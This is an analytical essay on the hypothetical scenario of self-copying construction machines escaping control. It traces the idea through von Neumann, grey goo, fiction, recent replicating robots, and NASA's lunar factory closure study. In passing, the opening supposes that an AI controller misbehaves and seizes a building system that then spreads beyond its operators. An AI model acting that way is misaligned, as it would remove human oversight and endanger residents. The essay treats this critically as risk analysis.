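# Runaway automated construction: what the scenario of self-copying building machines assumes

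## The scenario and the seven things it assumes

Runaway automated construction is a hypothetical disaster in which building machines escape their operators' control, multiply, and spread across the world. In the simplest version, a city has handed most of its building work to an automated system. The system consists of construction printers, which build walls or whole structures from a digital plan by depositing or assembling material, and the diggers, trucks and software that keep the printers supplied. The operators then lose control of the system because an intruder breaks in, an AI controller begins to misbehave, or somebody sends a faulty instruction; the word "compromise" covers all three. The system rebuilds the city to a plan that no resident chose. It also builds more machines of its own kind, which build more in turn, and they spread faster than people can stop them.

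Nothing like this has ever happened. The story is still open to examination, because it is a chain and most of its links are ordinary claims about engineering. Written out as an argument, it has seven premises:

1. The system can make all its own parts, down to the motors, bearings and computer chips.
2. It gets material as fast as it builds.
3. Its capacity doubles quickly.
4. Every machine receives the instructions it needs.
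5. Whoever or whatever captures the system keeps control of it as it grows.
6. Energy, chemical elements and space allow it to spread over the planet.
7. People notice too late, or act too late.

If all seven premises hold, the machines cover the world. The premises are not independent, though, and the first two largely determine the third. For example, a system that makes everything except one kind of chip can grow only as fast as somebody delivers that chip, however quickly it makes the rest.

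Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. If the machines act only on instructions from a centre, whoever holds the centre controls every machine, but anyone who cuts the signal stops them all. If each machine carries the whole plan, cutting the signal achieves little, but whoever has captured the machines can no longer easily change what they do.

What counts as "too late" in premise 7 depends on the speed in premise 3. A response that takes three months is prompt if the system doubles every two years, because the system will have grown by only about 9 per cent. The same response is hopeless if the system doubles every week, because it will have grown to some eight thousand times its original size.

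### A fixed job and a multiplying one

People tend to treat two claims in the scenario as one: that a captured system could rebuild a city, and that it could spread over the world.

Rebuilding a city is a construction job of fixed size, so a fleet of machines that never grows can finish it, given enough time. Such a fleet does not have to make its own chips. The job does not depend on premise 3, and it depends on premise 6 only for one place. Spreading over the world requires a self-replicator, because no existing fleet is anywhere near large enough. A self-replicator is a machine, or set of machines, that can make a working copy of itself in some environment.

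In an invented example, 100 printers each finish one house a month. Their output grows linearly, so after *t* months they have built 100 × *t* houses, and there are still 100 printers. If 100 machines instead spend their time copying themselves, and their number doubles every *T* months, there are 100 × 2^(*t*/*T*) machines after *t* months. The doubling time, *T*, determines how fast their number grows.

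| Time elapsed | Houses built by 100 printers that cannot multiply | Machines, if the stock doubles every month | Machines, if the stock doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 600 | 6,400 | 141 |
| 1 year | 1,200 | 409,600 | 200 |
| 2 years | 2,400 | 1.7 billion | 400 |
| 10 years | 12,000 | no meaningful figure | 102,400 |

The fixed fleet would need 200 years to build a city of 240,000 houses. The monthly doublers could spend a year only copying themselves and then build the whole city in the thirteenth month. The yearly doublers grow much more slowly. There are 400 of them after two years, few enough that a government that had not yet intervened could still count them.

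The missing entry in the table also matters. If each machine weighed a tonne, the machines that double every month would outweigh the Earth in their sixty-sixth month. Doubling therefore always stops, but people disagree about which shortage stops it and whether that happens at a thousand machines or at a trillion.

### Where the picture comes from

The idea that machines might multiply is older than the computer. In 1833 John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor, published a plan for a society without work, in which simple machines would make more of the same machines. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, found that Etzler based his finances on a tenfold increase in the number of machines every year, which means a doubling time of about 110 days. Etzler simply assumed this rate, and Taylor remarks that Etzler gave no thought to the continued supply of raw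 materials. Premise 3 was therefore being assumed, with a specific growth rate, long before anyone had examined premise 2 closely.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s. *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes his design, which has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape that carries the coded description of a machine. The building unit reads the tape and builds the machine it describes. The copying unit copies the tape for the new machine without interpreting it. The control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the machine that is reading it, the process produces a second such machine with its own tape, which can then repeat the process.

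The machine can copy itself because it uses the tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as something to copy. This answers an old objection that a machine holding a complete plan of itself would also need a plan of that plan, and so on without end.

This shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it shows much less about machines on a building site. Taylor and Dorin point out that von Neumann's theory left out fuel and energy, and that his machine could not repair itself. The only version he worked out in detail before his death in 1957 existed on an abstract grid of squares. One machine with its tape would have filled about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

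Von Neumann also saw that the answer depends on what one counts as a part. If the parts are too large, he warned, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, repeat a NASA study's example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. Self-replication would then be very simple. The robot does copy itself, in a sense, but someone else has built the rest of the copy. A claim that a machine "can copy itself" is therefore incomplete without a list of what the machine starts from.

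The idea that nobody can turn the machines off came from fiction. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories, built to withstand a world war, keeps producing goods after the war has ended. The institute that once ran the network can no longer tell the factories that the war is over. Every factory sends out teams to search for minerals, and several basic minerals have already run out. The survivors get the factories to fight each other over scarce materials, but then discover that one factory is launching metal seeds that grow into miniature factories.

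The physicist Freeman Dyson gave the third J. D. Bernal Lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972, according to Impearls (2002), a weblog that later reprinted the text with his permission. In the lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, Dyson (2002) assumed that people would learn in the following century to build machines that multiply and coordinate as skilfully as the cells of a bird. A single "egg machine" with the right program would produce an industrial complex able to take on economic tasks of any size, such as building cities or power stations, launching spaceships, or raising chickens.

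Freitas and Merkle count Dyson as perhaps one of the first scientists to voice concern about such machines, because he added that the technology, used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". Yet in his account the programs stay under human control, and the disaster he had in mind comes from people getting what they asked for, so it does not depend on premise 5. He thought that people might strictly limit the machines on Earth, for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and that their true place was the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where sunlight and rock could sustain them.

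K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, imagined self-copying machines of microscopic size. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he warned of tough artificial "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this danger grey goo to make the point that replicators able to wipe out life need not be grey or gooey, and might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. Robert Freitas prefers the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the living world. By 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix were arguing in a paper that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) introduced the paper to the press.

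Much of the speed people imagine in runaway construction probably comes from grey goo, and construction machines could not easily match it. Drexler's example was a device that copies itself in a thousand seconds while floating in a bottle of suitable chemicals. A construction printer weighs tonnes, contains chips and motors, and needs concrete delivered to it.

The closest match to the whole scenario is Tsutomu Nihei's manga *Blame!* (1997–2003), which takes place inside a structure that fills much of what used to be the solar system. The structure began as a far smaller city on Earth, built by robots called Builders. People directed the Builders through a network that only people with a certain genetic marker could use. After an engineered virus removed the marker from the whole population, nobody could log in, and the Builders kept building without a plan or an end.

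People can no longer give orders to Dick's factories or Nihei's Builders, but nobody has seized control of the machines and steered them to a purpose. This loss of control is a weaker condition than premise 5 as it stands, and it would be enough for disaster if the machines could carry on indefinitely without new orders. Both stories assume that they can, and that they have the parts and energy to do so. The stories are evidence only of where the fear comes from.

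### Accident, deliberate construction, and a whole industry

The description so far could fit three quite different events, and much confusion comes from using the plausible features of one to argue for another.

The first is an accident, in which a fault or a break-in affects a system that nobody meant to spread. For microscopic machines, Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group. A grey goo device would have to combine five capabilities in one small package: moving through the environment, protecting itself with a shell, carrying a full set of blueprints with computers to interpret them, breaking down whatever chemicals it meets into simple feedstock, and turning that feedstock into new devices. A desktop factory built from tiny fabricators would have the last of these, and its fabricators would be inert once unplugged. The Center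 concluded that molecular manufacturing carries "absolutely no risk" of producing grey goo by accident.

That phrase is stronger than this kind of engineering reasoning usually justifies, but the reasoning is sound and also applies to larger machines. Compromising a machine that lays concrete changes who controls it but does not give it the ability to make chips. The accident version therefore requires premise 1 to be true already of an ordinary construction system for some unrelated reason, and it is hard to think of one.

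If somebody deliberately sets out to build a machine that can copy itself, the first four premises become design goals. The same Center held that the laws of physics do not appear to rule out a grey goo device, and that someone might one day combine the five capabilities on purpose. It saw almost no commercial or military value in doing so, and worried more about blackmailers and the kind of hobbyists who release computer viruses.

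The reasons to build larger self-replicators are more legitimate. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, Taylor and Dorin (2020) explain that the makers would pay for one machine, send it somewhere inaccessible, and let it produce the rest there. They mention turning seawater into fresh water and building solar collectors as possible uses. The hard step is deciding to build such a machine, and once it exists, an accident is a serious possibility.

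In the third version, mines, smelters, chip plants, robot factories and trucks could together produce another of each, though none could copy itself alone. Taylor and Dorin see no obvious theoretical reason why engineers couldn't design a group of machines that collectively builds a copy of every member. They also note that other machines probably made every component of a modern toaster or telephone. The world's industry as a whole already makes its own parts, but with a great deal of human labour.

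Samuel Butler described this arrangement in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. He argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need people to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs the bumblebee. In the third version, robots take over the role that people play in this comparison, so the stock of machines can grow without waiting for more people.

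Premise 1 is most believable in this version, and premise 7 takes a different form. An industry that doubles its mines and power stations cannot escape notice the way a hidden workshop might for a while, and for most of its growth it would have owners, customers and governments who wanted more of it. People might see everything and still act too late, because no single new factory looks like the one to refuse. "Autofac" fits this version better than it fits the other two, because each of Dick's factories keeps to its own territory and only the network as a whole has no limit.

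## Which machines can copy themselves

All three versions of the scenario need machines that make more machines. Engineers call a wide range of devices "self-replicating", but these devices differ greatly in how much help they need. For example, a blacksmith with a hammer, tongs, an anvil and a forge can make another hammer and pair of tongs and, with more trouble, another anvil and forge. These tools can't multiply on their own, because they need a smith to use them and other people to produce the iron and charcoal.

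Chris Phoenix and K. Eric Drexler used the blacksmith as an example in their 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They called such a set of tools autoproductive, which means that the tools can make a duplicate set, but only with substantial outside help. With this term added, machines fall into four kinds:

1. A product-making machine makes things that are of no use for building another such machine. A loom makes cloth, and nobody can build a loom out of cloth.
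2. An autoproductive system can make a second set of its own tools, while people supply the skill, the power and most of the materials.
3. A self-replicator in a prepared environment does the copying itself, but only where somebody has laid out what it needs, such as finished parts, electricity and instructions.
4. A free-range replicator copies itself in an unstructured environment from what it finds there. Bacteria and weeds do this, and no machine yet does.

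Of these machines, only a free-range replicator could keep multiplying after people stopped supplying it, so the simplest version of the scenario requires one.

Machines can multiply quickly without being able to copy themselves unaided. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme in which tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, repeatedly doubling their number until they cover both surfaces. This growth is exponential, but the arms depend on parts made by lithography (the process that patterns computer chips) and on power and control signals from outside. Freitas and Merkle therefore call the scheme very "inherently safe". Their book also recommends the name "exponential assembly" over "self-replication", because these machines, unlike living things, do not carry their own instructions.

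### Why an efficient factory cannot run away

Phoenix and Drexler were writing about molecular manufacturing, the building of products from the molecules up. They start from the premise that manufacturers want productive capacity that grows quickly and cheaply.

A factory that can make the parts of a second factory can provide such growth without three abilities that a runaway machine would need.

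A self-copying manufacturing system does not have to move. Its machines can stay in fixed positions and pass the work along, as in an ordinary factory. Its owner can also buy purified feedstock, the prepared material a machine takes in, so the system does not have to process wild materials such as soil or leaves. Equipment for breaking those down would only take up space and use energy.

The third ability is storing and copying a description of itself. The factory can do without this too, because an outside computer can send it instructions for whatever it is to make. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) puts von Neumann's logic into symbols. Let *A* be a machine that builds whatever a description specifies, and let *d*(*X*) be the description of a machine *X*. Then

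(*A*, *d*(*X*)) → *X*

means that *A*, given the description of *X*, builds *X*. If somebody gives *A* its own description, *A* builds a second *A*. But *A* does not copy descriptions, so the second machine comes without one and cannot reproduce until somebody supplies it. Von Neumann's complete machine, *D*, has the copying unit that *A* lacks, so its offspring comes with a description:

(*D*, *d*(*D*)) → (*D*, *d*(*D*))

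A factory that takes its instructions from outside is like *A*. It can build another factory, but the new one sits idle until instructions arrive.

An efficient factory therefore lacks mobility, a way to supply itself from its surroundings and a plan of its own. Its designers left these out because each would make the factory bigger, slower or more expensive, not as a safety measure. A malfunction could not turn the factory into a runaway replicator, because somebody would first have to design and install the missing equipment.

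Phoenix and Drexler also said that such a factory need not be capable of "incremental mutation". Bacteria can gradually acquire new abilities because they pass on small copying errors, some of which are useful. A factory that receives a checked file from outside for each job has nothing comparable to pass on, so a manufacturing error results in a faulty product rather than a new kind of factory.

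The paper's conclusion is about what manufacturers need, and it accepts that no law of nature forbids a free-range replicator. It says people could use advanced nanotechnology to build one, though "with great difficulty and little incentive", and calls for a ban on building anything like it. It treats mass-produced weapons as the greater danger because they would be easier to make and would attract more investment. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, also lists weapons first. It describes new weapons that a very small manufacturing base could produce cheaply and in quantity, then adds that some people also expect tiny self-replicating machines.

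The claim about incentives is probably the weakest step. Freitas and Merkle reply that somebody may still build a machine that is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary. The 2004 paper may also underrate defence as a motive. 4brad's *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a weblog post by a member of the Foresight circle, recounts a dinner at which the inventor Ray Kurzweil worried that the move away from self-replicating assemblers was largely political, and that people would still need them as a defence against hostile ones. Governments that came to believe this would have more than "little incentive" to build them.

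### Building robots move

A nanofactory could sit on a desk, but a building robot has to travel, because buildings are larger than the machines that make them and stand in different places. The robot therefore has mobility, which is one of the three abilities a nanofactory lacks. It would still lack two of the five capabilities on the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list (mobility, shell, control, metabolism and fabrication).

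A robot made for outdoor work already has mobility and what amounts to a shell, a housing that keeps out rain and dust. It may also have control in the Center's sense, since an ordinary onboard computer could store a plan of the robot. It has no metabolism, because it cannot turn clay, ore or scrap into feedstock. Its fabrication is very limited, since it can lay concrete or stack blocks but cannot make a motor or a chip.

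So a building robot could have three of the five capabilities before anyone tried to make it dangerous. Freitas and Merkle advise designers to restrict a system in several ways at once, including its autonomy, what it can consume and whether it can move. Because building robots can move, restricting what they can consume becomes far more important.

The difference in size also weakens the analogy. Grey goo would have to fit all five capabilities into one microscopic device, but a construction system can spread them over many machines. In a fully automated industry, mines and smelters would provide the metabolism and factories would provide the fabrication, so the industry as a whole would come close to being a free-range replicator.

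The 2004 argument still rules out accidental runaway construction, because a contractor who can order motors has no reason to pay for robots that make them. Machines on an ordinary building site can now move around, but they cannot copy themselves because they cannot make their parts or find their own materials.

### Five machines, from concrete printers to humanoid factories

The usual construction printer cannot copy itself. It extrudes concrete in layers to form walls, as Fabbaloo's *Robot Assembled Voxels Could Challenge Concrete 3D Printing* (2026) describes, but the printer itself contains steel, motors and electronics. An outside manufacturer makes it, and a crew runs it from a digital plan.

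Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to design a desktop plastic printer that could print many of its own parts. By May 2008 one RepRap had produced the plastic parts for a second, and the second had printed a part for a third. People bought the motors, metal rods and electronics and assembled each machine. Hobbyists have since built large numbers of RepRaps because they wanted printers.

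*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022), from MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, presents a design for construction robots made from the same blocks as the structures they build. The blocks, called voxels, are hollow lattice cubes about 10 centimetres across that weigh 65 grams each and pass power and data to their neighbours. Adding motors and grippers to the voxels makes a robot that moves over the structure like an inchworm.

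The team built the voxels and an assembler robot, but the robot copied itself only in simulation. An outside firm printed the circuit boards, the motors were standard commercial servos, and the researchers made the remaining parts with laboratory machines. A central computer plans the work and decides, given a limited stock of parts, whether a robot should add to the structure, build another robot of its own size or build a larger one. Gershenfeld said in MIT News' *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that the team was "almost — but not quite" able to have one robot make another that walks away.

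The 2022 paper also gives speed as a reason for wanting robots that copy themselves. A single robot building a solid cube with sides 2^*N* voxels long, fetching one voxel at a time, takes time proportional to 2^(4*N*). A cube twice as wide therefore takes sixteen times as long to build, because it has eight times as many voxels and each travels about twice as far. If the robots first multiply until there are 2^*N* of them, a cube twice as wide takes only eight times as long. If they also build bigger robots that carry bigger blocks, it takes four times as long.

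This incentive comes from ordinary construction work and is stronger than the one Phoenix and Drexler saw for nanomachines. But it is an incentive to assemble more robots from a depot of finished parts, and the calculation includes no benefit from a robot being able to smelt ore.

In 2024 the group had a robot build a copy of itself in hardware. The robot in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, by Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, had eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. Magnetic joints had been too weak, so the new modules joined with solder, which took about six minutes to melt and cool at each joint. A person fed in the modules by hand, and the first robot stacked them. Near the end the first robot could no longer reach far enough, so the unfinished copy moved to where the first could add the last modules. A central computer had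 planned the movements.

This produced one new robot, which then helped the first build a small beam. In a separate test, a robot walked back and forth along a row of voxels and failed 7.1 per cent of the time, mainly because it could not detect when a step had gone wrong. If every step has that chance of failing, independently of the others, the robot has only about an even chance of taking nine steps without a mistake. Machines that multiply unattended would need to be far more reliable.

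Gershenfeld still lists "self-reproducing robots" among his current projects in *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, but the group's work on actual buildings does not depend on them. *Robotically assembled building blocks could make construction more efficient and sustainable* (MIT News, April 2026) describes newer inchworm robots that drop voxels into place and step on them to lock them together. The team estimated that 20 such robots working in parallel could match or beat existing automated methods.

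The next step is a larger trial in Bhutan. According to Construction Briefing's *MIT and Bhutan partner on robotic construction pilot for sustainable smart city*, the partners have signed a two-year agreement that covers possible use in a proposed new city. Gershenfeld says they will use a digital workshop there to "replicate the robots". This differs from the runaway scenario because the workshop makes the copies, rather than other robots.

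The most recent copying experiment comes from Columbia University. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes robots made of identical modules, each with two motors, a battery, a small computer and docking magnets. Three modules make a "trilobite" and five make a "seal". A human operator watched the parent robot and steered it from a web browser with commands to step forward, turn left or turn right. The parent picked up spare modules one by one until it had enough for a second robot. The new modules then folded into shape, and a pre-programmed movement pulled the two robots apart.

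Zhang and colleagues write the process for a robot of *n* modules as

*R*(*O*) + *E* → *R*(*O* ∪ *E*) → *R*(*O*) + *R*(*E*)

where *O* is the set of *n* modules in the parent, *E* is a set of *n* modules from the surroundings, and *R* is the robot that a set of modules forms. The parent keeps all its own modules, so there are two complete robots at the end. The formula also shows the limit on growth. Each copy uses up *n* finished modules, so a floor with 500 spare modules could yield at most 100 new seals, however well the robots worked.

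The team reported two successful copies, one of each design. The new seal could turn under the operator's commands, but nobody has tested whether it could make another seal. Zhang and colleagues call the workspace unstructured because the spare modules were scattered, but the seal's workspace held exactly the five modules it needed.

The team plans to replace the operator with sensors and software. That job looks fairly easy to automate, since the operator only chooses among three commands, judges by eye whether two modules have docked, and triggers the separation. The robots play no part in making the modules, which would be much harder to automate.

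The boldest claim comes from the Chinese company UBTECH, which says its factory in Liuzhou fully realises a model of robots building robots (Kanchwala, 2026, *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*). The factory began production on 12 September 2026 with a stated capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, or one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour days, which looks more like a human working year than round-the-clock operation.

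UBTECH's own humanoids unstack, load and carry materials there alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Final assembly relies on other equipment, including robotic arms, driverless vehicles, rotating worktables and power-assisted lifting devices. A digital system that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules the work and tracks the parts.

Much of the difficult manufacturing happens before the parts reach the plant. People's Daily's *Robots construyendo robots* (2026) quotes Pang Jianxin, a UBTECH vice-president, as saying that without China's supply chain it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost. A humanoid that carries a box of motors to an assembly station is doing useful work, but it is not copying itself, just as a forklift doing the same job would not be.

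A similar line had opened in Foshan in March. Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line* reports that it can make more than 10,000 robots a year and that all 24 of its assembly processes are "fully digitalized". That phrase describes how the plant manages its work and does not mean that robots do all of it.

| Machine | Who makes the parts | Who directs the work | Copying shown | Kind |
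|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction printer | Outside manufacturers | A crew with a digital plan | None | Product-making machine |
| RepRap | The printer makes plastic parts; people buy the rest | People, who also assemble it | Plastic parts for a second printer by 2008; many built since | Autoproductive system |
| MIT robots, 2022 | Suppliers and researchers | A central computer | Simulation only | Design for a self-replicator in a prepared environment |
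| MIT robots, 2024 | Suppliers and researchers | A central computer, with a person feeding in modules | One robot of eight modules | Nearly a self-replicator in a prepared environment |
| Columbia robots, 2026 | Suppliers and researchers | A human operator | One copy of three modules and one of five | Between the two middle kinds |
| UBTECH factory, 2026 | UBTECH and its suppliers | People and scheduling software | Factory production, with robots moving materials | Autoproductive system, with people doing much of the work |

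The last column involves some judgement. The Columbia parent gathers every module itself, but it depends on its operator much as a hammer depends on a smith. Someone who counted the operator as part of the environment could call the parent a self-replicator.

The second column is less open to dispute, because nobody in any of these cases has shown a robot making the motors, batteries or chips for its own copy. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a 2020 review, found that self-reproducing robots were not yet fully autonomous and typically needed somebody to provide the building blocks. Researchers have since made progress on assembling the blocks, but somebody still has to provide them. Hod Lipson, one of the Columbia researchers, said in Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* that runaway copying is not a worry at present because people have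 to build the parts.

### Copying as a test of danger

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* compares two imaginary nanofactories to argue that a machine that can copy itself is not necessarily more dangerous than one that cannot.

The first machine takes in canisters of acetylene, a simple gas, and perhaps other refined chemicals. It builds these into tiny standard blocks, called nanoblocks, and assembles the nanoblocks into products. The second takes in cassettes of ready-made nanoblocks and does only the final assembly, which is perhaps a tenth of what the first one does. Both can make the same range of products because they share the same final assembly step.

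The second factory is fairly easy to turn into a self-replicator. It only puts nanoblocks together, so it is simple enough that engineers could probably design it to consist entirely of nanoblocks, and it could then assemble a copy of itself. The first factory can make the second, but neither can make the first, because that would also require making the specialised machinery that turns gas into nanoblocks. By the essay's guess, this would take about a hundred times as much mechanism.

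The essay argues that a hostile government trying to acquire the whole technology would gain more from the first factory, which cannot copy itself, than from the second. Whoever captures the second can make as many copies as they like, but all of them will be useless without nanoblocks from somewhere else. The essay concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" as a criterion for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

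The comparison is a good argument about theft, because a thief gains whatever the machine can do that the thief could not already do. The same is true of existing machines. Any government would rather lose Columbia's seal than a chip plant, even though the seal has made another seal and a chip plant cannot copy itself.

The argument about accidents is less complete. A faulty self-copying factory in a warehouse full of nanoblocks could fill the warehouse with factories, which the acetylene-fed factory could not do. The damage would end when the nanoblocks ran out, but the stock might be large. The comparison also leaves out free-range replicators. Both factories need supplies that somebody has to buy, but the ability to copy itself would matter enormously in a machine that could gather its own supplies.

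A better test would therefore be what a machine needs from outside to copy itself, and whether anyone can withhold it. Freitas came close to this in 2000, when he called for an international moratorium on a narrow class of experiments. According to Freitas and Merkle, the ban would have covered "autonomous foraging replicators" built as non-biological hardware, but not computer simulations. Columbia's seal would be legal under that rule, because it neither steers itself nor makes anything from raw material. A robot that found its own scrap metal and turned it into more robots would be banned, even if each copy took a year.

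## Making every part: closure and bought-in parts

In engineering, closure is the degree to which a system supplies the matter, energy and information needed to copy itself. Freitas and Merkle illustrate this with a factory taken apart down to the last screw. If the factory cannot make every one of these pieces, it lacks closure of parts and cannot fully copy itself.

Closure of matter means the system can carry out every physical step, from getting raw material to fitting the last part. Closure of energy means it can generate enough power in the right form, and closure of information means it can direct all the work. A system can have some of these without the others. A factory on the Moon that people controlled from Earth could have full closure of matter and energy but only partial closure of information. Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that full closure of information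 is possible, since viruses copy themselves without direction, though they depend on a host computer for all their matter and energy.

The factory must be able to make every part, and it must make enough of each one fast enough. If its bearing machine can make any bearing but needs two years to make enough for one copy, the factory cannot copy itself in less than two years.

A bought-in part is a part or substance that the system needs but cannot make. Researchers call it a "vitamin", after vitamin C, which people must get from food although most other vertebrates make their own. In the runaway scenario, these parts may well be stolen rather than bought.

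### The last few per cent

Researchers usually state closure as a percentage of mass. Freitas and Merkle report that early studies of manufacturing in space reached 90 to 96 per cent closure for particular factories that did not have to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent consisted of light, hard-to-make items such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Mass is a sensible measure for a lunar base because everything from Earth has to go up on a rocket. With 96 per cent closure, people would have to launch only a twenty-fifth as much material. On Earth, a lorry can deliver the missing 4 per cent cheaply, so a system's ability to grow depends less on the percentage than on whether it can keep getting the missing parts.

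Suppose that a construction machine weighs a tonne and can make all of itself except a one-kilogram controller, the circuit board that runs its motors. Its closure is 99.9 per cent by mass. An intruder takes over 1,000 of these machines and a warehouse that holds 10,000 controllers. Each new machine uses up one controller, so the 1,000 machines can become 11,000 and no more. The number of doublings, *d*, is given by

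2^*d* = 11,000 / 1,000 = 11, so *d* = log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5

More generally, if *N* machines start with *S* parts in stock and each new machine needs *v* of them, the number of machines can double log₂(1 + *S*/(*vN*)) times. The part's weight does not affect this limit, so if engineers halved the weight of the controller and raised closure to 99.95 per cent, growth would still stop at 11,000 machines.

Suppose a supplier, unaware of the takeover, keeps delivering 500 controllers a month. Once the warehouse is empty, the system can add only 500 machines a month, however many it already has, so its growth becomes linear.

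| Time elapsed | Machines that make every part and double monthly | With 10,000 controllers and no deliveries | With 10,000 controllers and 500 more a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 4 months | 16,000 | 11,000 | 13,000 |
| 6 months | 64,000 | 11,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 year | 4.1 million | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 years | 16.8 billion | 11,000 | 23,000 |

The columns are identical for the first three months, so an observer could not tell from the number of machines alone whether they were about to run out of controllers. After two years, the system with deliveries would need almost four more years to double again. Even linear growth would eventually end, because controllers wear out. If each one lasts five years, deliveries of 500 a month can keep only 30,000 machines running.

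The calculation is less comforting if the stock is large. With a million controllers, the original 1,000 machines could grow to about a million, nearly ten doublings. That would be a catastrophe for any city, though the machines still could not cover the world.

In the accident version of the scenario, growth would stop almost at once, because an ordinary construction printer consists of bought-in parts.

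### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group met at the University of Santa Clara and designed a factory that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The group's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), describes a 100-tonne seed, the starting set of machines. The seed would take a year to unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. It would then produce 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one more factory.

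Robots would dig up the soil around the disc, and chemical plants would separate it into elements. Other machines would cast and cut parts, which robots would then assemble.

| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | Tells robots where they are | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, bury waste | 4.4 |
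| Chemical processing | Extracts elements and makes reagents | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication, without the chip plant | Makes parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | Puts parts together and maintains the factory | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | Directs the work | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supplies power | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

The group chose 100 tonnes partly because about four Apollo missions could have carried that much to the Moon, and partly because some equipment would not work if it were much smaller. It took one year as a trial value for the copying time, then checked whether the design was consistent with it. The doubling time was therefore an assumption, much as it had been for Etzler.

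The total in the table does not include the chip plant, which was the most difficult component and had one of the least certain mass estimates. The main report gives the plant's mass as 3 tonnes, while one of its appendices, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, gives 7 tonnes and cites a personal communication.

Freitas and Merkle explain that the group aimed for 100 per cent closure of materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily of information, because people on Earth might direct the work. For materials, it calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain each chemical element. For an element *n*,

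*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

where *O*ₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil's mass, and *E*ₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the group set at 0.93 for every element. *R*ₙ is then the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory.

Let *R* be the amount of soil the factory processes for each kilogram it builds. If *R* is at least *R*ₙ, the factory has all it needs of element *n*, and that element contributes its full share, *O*ₙ, to closure. Otherwise, it contributes only *O*ₙ × *R*/*R*ₙ. The closure of the whole factory is the sum of the contributions of all the elements.

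For example, suppose that hydrogen makes up 0.1 per cent of a factory and 0.005 per cent of the soil. The factory needs about 21.5 kilograms of soil per kilogram built. If it processes only 10 kilograms, it gets less than half the hydrogen it needs. But if every other element is plentiful, its closure by mass is about 99.95 per cent. Closure by mass can therefore be high even when an element or a controller is missing.

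The group applied its method to three lists of elements. A factory using all 84 elements in the group's estimate of American industrial consumption would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram built to reach full closure. A list of 28 elements reduced this to 1,631 kilograms, and the group's own 18-element design reduced it to 45 kilograms. All three passed 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms, so most of the soil was needed for the last 10 per cent.

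The 18-element design therefore reached 100 per cent closure of materials on paper, with nothing left to import, but the report advised that in practice it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and bring the rest from Earth. A second appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, identifies hydrogen as the critical element. At a trial ratio of 40 to 1, the factory would process 4,000 tonnes of soil a year and get 200 kilograms of hydrogen. This would be just enough if the factory lost no more than 5 per cent of it. One remedy for greater losses was to import hydrogen. On Earth, hydrogen is unlikely to be the limiting element because the oceans contain so much of it.

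The same appendix shows that premise 1, that the system can make all its parts, conflicts with premise 3, that it doubles quickly. A factory that extracted all 84 industrial elements from poor soil would take roughly 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because it would have to process so much soil to get the rarest ones. The group cut the time to a year by designing a factory that did without most of these elements.

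The 100 per cent figure also covers only elements, and turning purified silicon, boron and phosphorus into a working chip takes many more steps. To prove closure of parts, the group would have had to list every part in the seed and show that the factory could make enough of each within a year. The fabrication appendix estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work and treats it as beyond the scope of the study.

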